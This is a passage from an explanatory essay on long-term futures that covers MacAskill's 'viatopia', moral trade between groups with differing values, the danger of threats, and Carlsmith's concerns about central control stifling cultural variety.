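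MacAskill's more recent proposal, "viatopia", doesn't require a pause. Viatopia is a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* summarises MacAskill (2025) as describing a society with a very low risk of catastrophe, many thriving moral views, open options and careful collective decisions. Forethought published an essay on viatopia in January 2026. The proposal avoids choosing final values in advance, but viatopia's institutions would still have to keep any one group from taking over.

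### Trade between people who never agree

If reflection doesn't lead people to the same values, they may still be able to bargain. Forethought calls this moral trade. Suppose Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. Bob starts recycling, and in return Annie stops littering. Each thinks the world is better, though neither has changed their mind.

Trades could be far more valuable in space. Suppose two groups share 100 star systems, ten of which contain living planets. The first group cares only about preserving living planets. The second wants to fill star systems with happy people and values all 100 equally. If each group takes half of each kind of system, both get 50% of what they want. If the first group takes the ten systems with living planets and the second takes the other 90, the first gets everything it wants and the second gets 90%.

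Groups with different values can also share resources. If one group values bliss and another wisdom, they might create people who are both blissful and wise. A minority that cared about the welfare of digital minds might pay others to treat those minds better, which could be cheap if the others didn't feel strongly about it.

Trade works less well when groups want to use the same things in incompatible ways. If both groups wanted all 100 star systems for different purposes, and no arrangement could serve both, the best they could do would be to divide the systems. People with similar values may therefore gain less from trade than people with different values. For example, two believers who each want every temple for their own god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

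The timing of a bargain also matters. Someone who is poor today might give up any claim on distant galaxies in exchange for a comfortable life. Once they are comfortable, they may want more galaxies for their own sake, and a small payment will no longer satisfy them. This is a reason to bargain early, but people who do so know less about what they will value after reflection.

Moral trade can prevent a disagreement from leading to the loss of nearly everything of value, but it doesn't correct anyone's values. If every powerful group is wrong in the same way, nobody will bargain for the alternative. This is more likely if only a few people hold power, because some moral views may then have no representative. Majority rule could also prevent useful trades by banning things that a minority values highly and others merely dislike.

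Threats are probably the most serious danger. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless an animal lover gave up some land. Whether or not the animal lover gives up the land, they are worse off than if the other person had never existed. If suffering matters much more than happiness, carrying out even a few threats could ruin an otherwise good future. Suppose people use 95% of resources well and 5% to carry out threats, and each unit used for threats does 20 times as much harm as a well-used unit does good. The harm would then slightly outweigh the good.

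Threats and competition after a trade both create a need for enforcement. The group with ten living planets has to be able to keep them, even if its neighbour uses the other 90 systems to build weapons. Forethought hopes that superintelligent AI could make unbreakable contracts, but these might also bind people to a bargain that their descendants would regard as a terrible mistake.

### Can a society protect values without stopping change?

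Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least to stop minds that value only growth. This might mean bans on creating such minds, or limits on reproduction, military power, technology and space settlement. He compares this to the Greek god Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. A government that stops dangerous rivals before they become powerful may also destroy successors that would have been better than it.

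Carlsmith warns that central control might bring stagnation, incompetence or tyranny, or an authority that, like a medieval guild, keeps out anyone with a better method. Its supporters tend to picture their favourite version of it instead. Control may also fail to stop selection, which would continue among officials and factions inside the government, where those who valued power for its own sake might rise fastest.

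A global tyranny could last longer than a national one. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that without an outside world for comparison, the rulers would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible. Their economy could stagnate without falling behind any other. They could also protect themselves by avoiding all change, which is easier than working out which changes are dangerous.

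Restraint and variety therefore conflict. Suppose a civilisation is stuck at a low peak, and each culture has a 1% chance per century of discovering a much better set of norms. With 100 independent cultures, the chance that at least one discovers it in the next century is 63%, compared with 1% for a single world culture. Every culture can then benefit from the discovery if the others can see that the new norms work and are free to copy them.

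But the competition that spreads those norms can also remove fragile values. Suppose half of the 100 cultures treat foreigners generously and so have 2% fewer successors per generation than the others. If nobody copies or protects the generous cultures, their share falls from 50% to about 12% after 100 generations. A world government could protect them by making every culture generous and forbidding further changes, but the civilisation might then stay at its low peak.

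A world authority could reduce this conflict by paying generous cultures just enough to cancel their 2% disadvantage, while leaving every other norm open to competition. This would apply Bostrom's subsidy to a single value and keep the 100 cultures that make discoveries likely. However, officials would have to choose the right value to protect. In the earlier example of the lending village, they might have decided that debt bondage was a precious tradition and paid villages to keep it, which would have stopped those villages from replacing it with a fair court.

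The authority could also restrict how cultures compete without deciding which values should win. It could ban conquest and protect people's right to leave, while letting cultures copy one another and attract migrants. This would help peaceful minorities survive and preserve the variety that a civilisation needs if it gets stuck on poor values. The right to leave would put pressure on cultures that mistreat their members, though it would do little for animals, young children or digital minds that can't leave. These rules also wouldn't stop a less generous culture from slowly outgrowing the others, so the authority might still have to choose between letting a good value disappear and giving itself more power to protect it.
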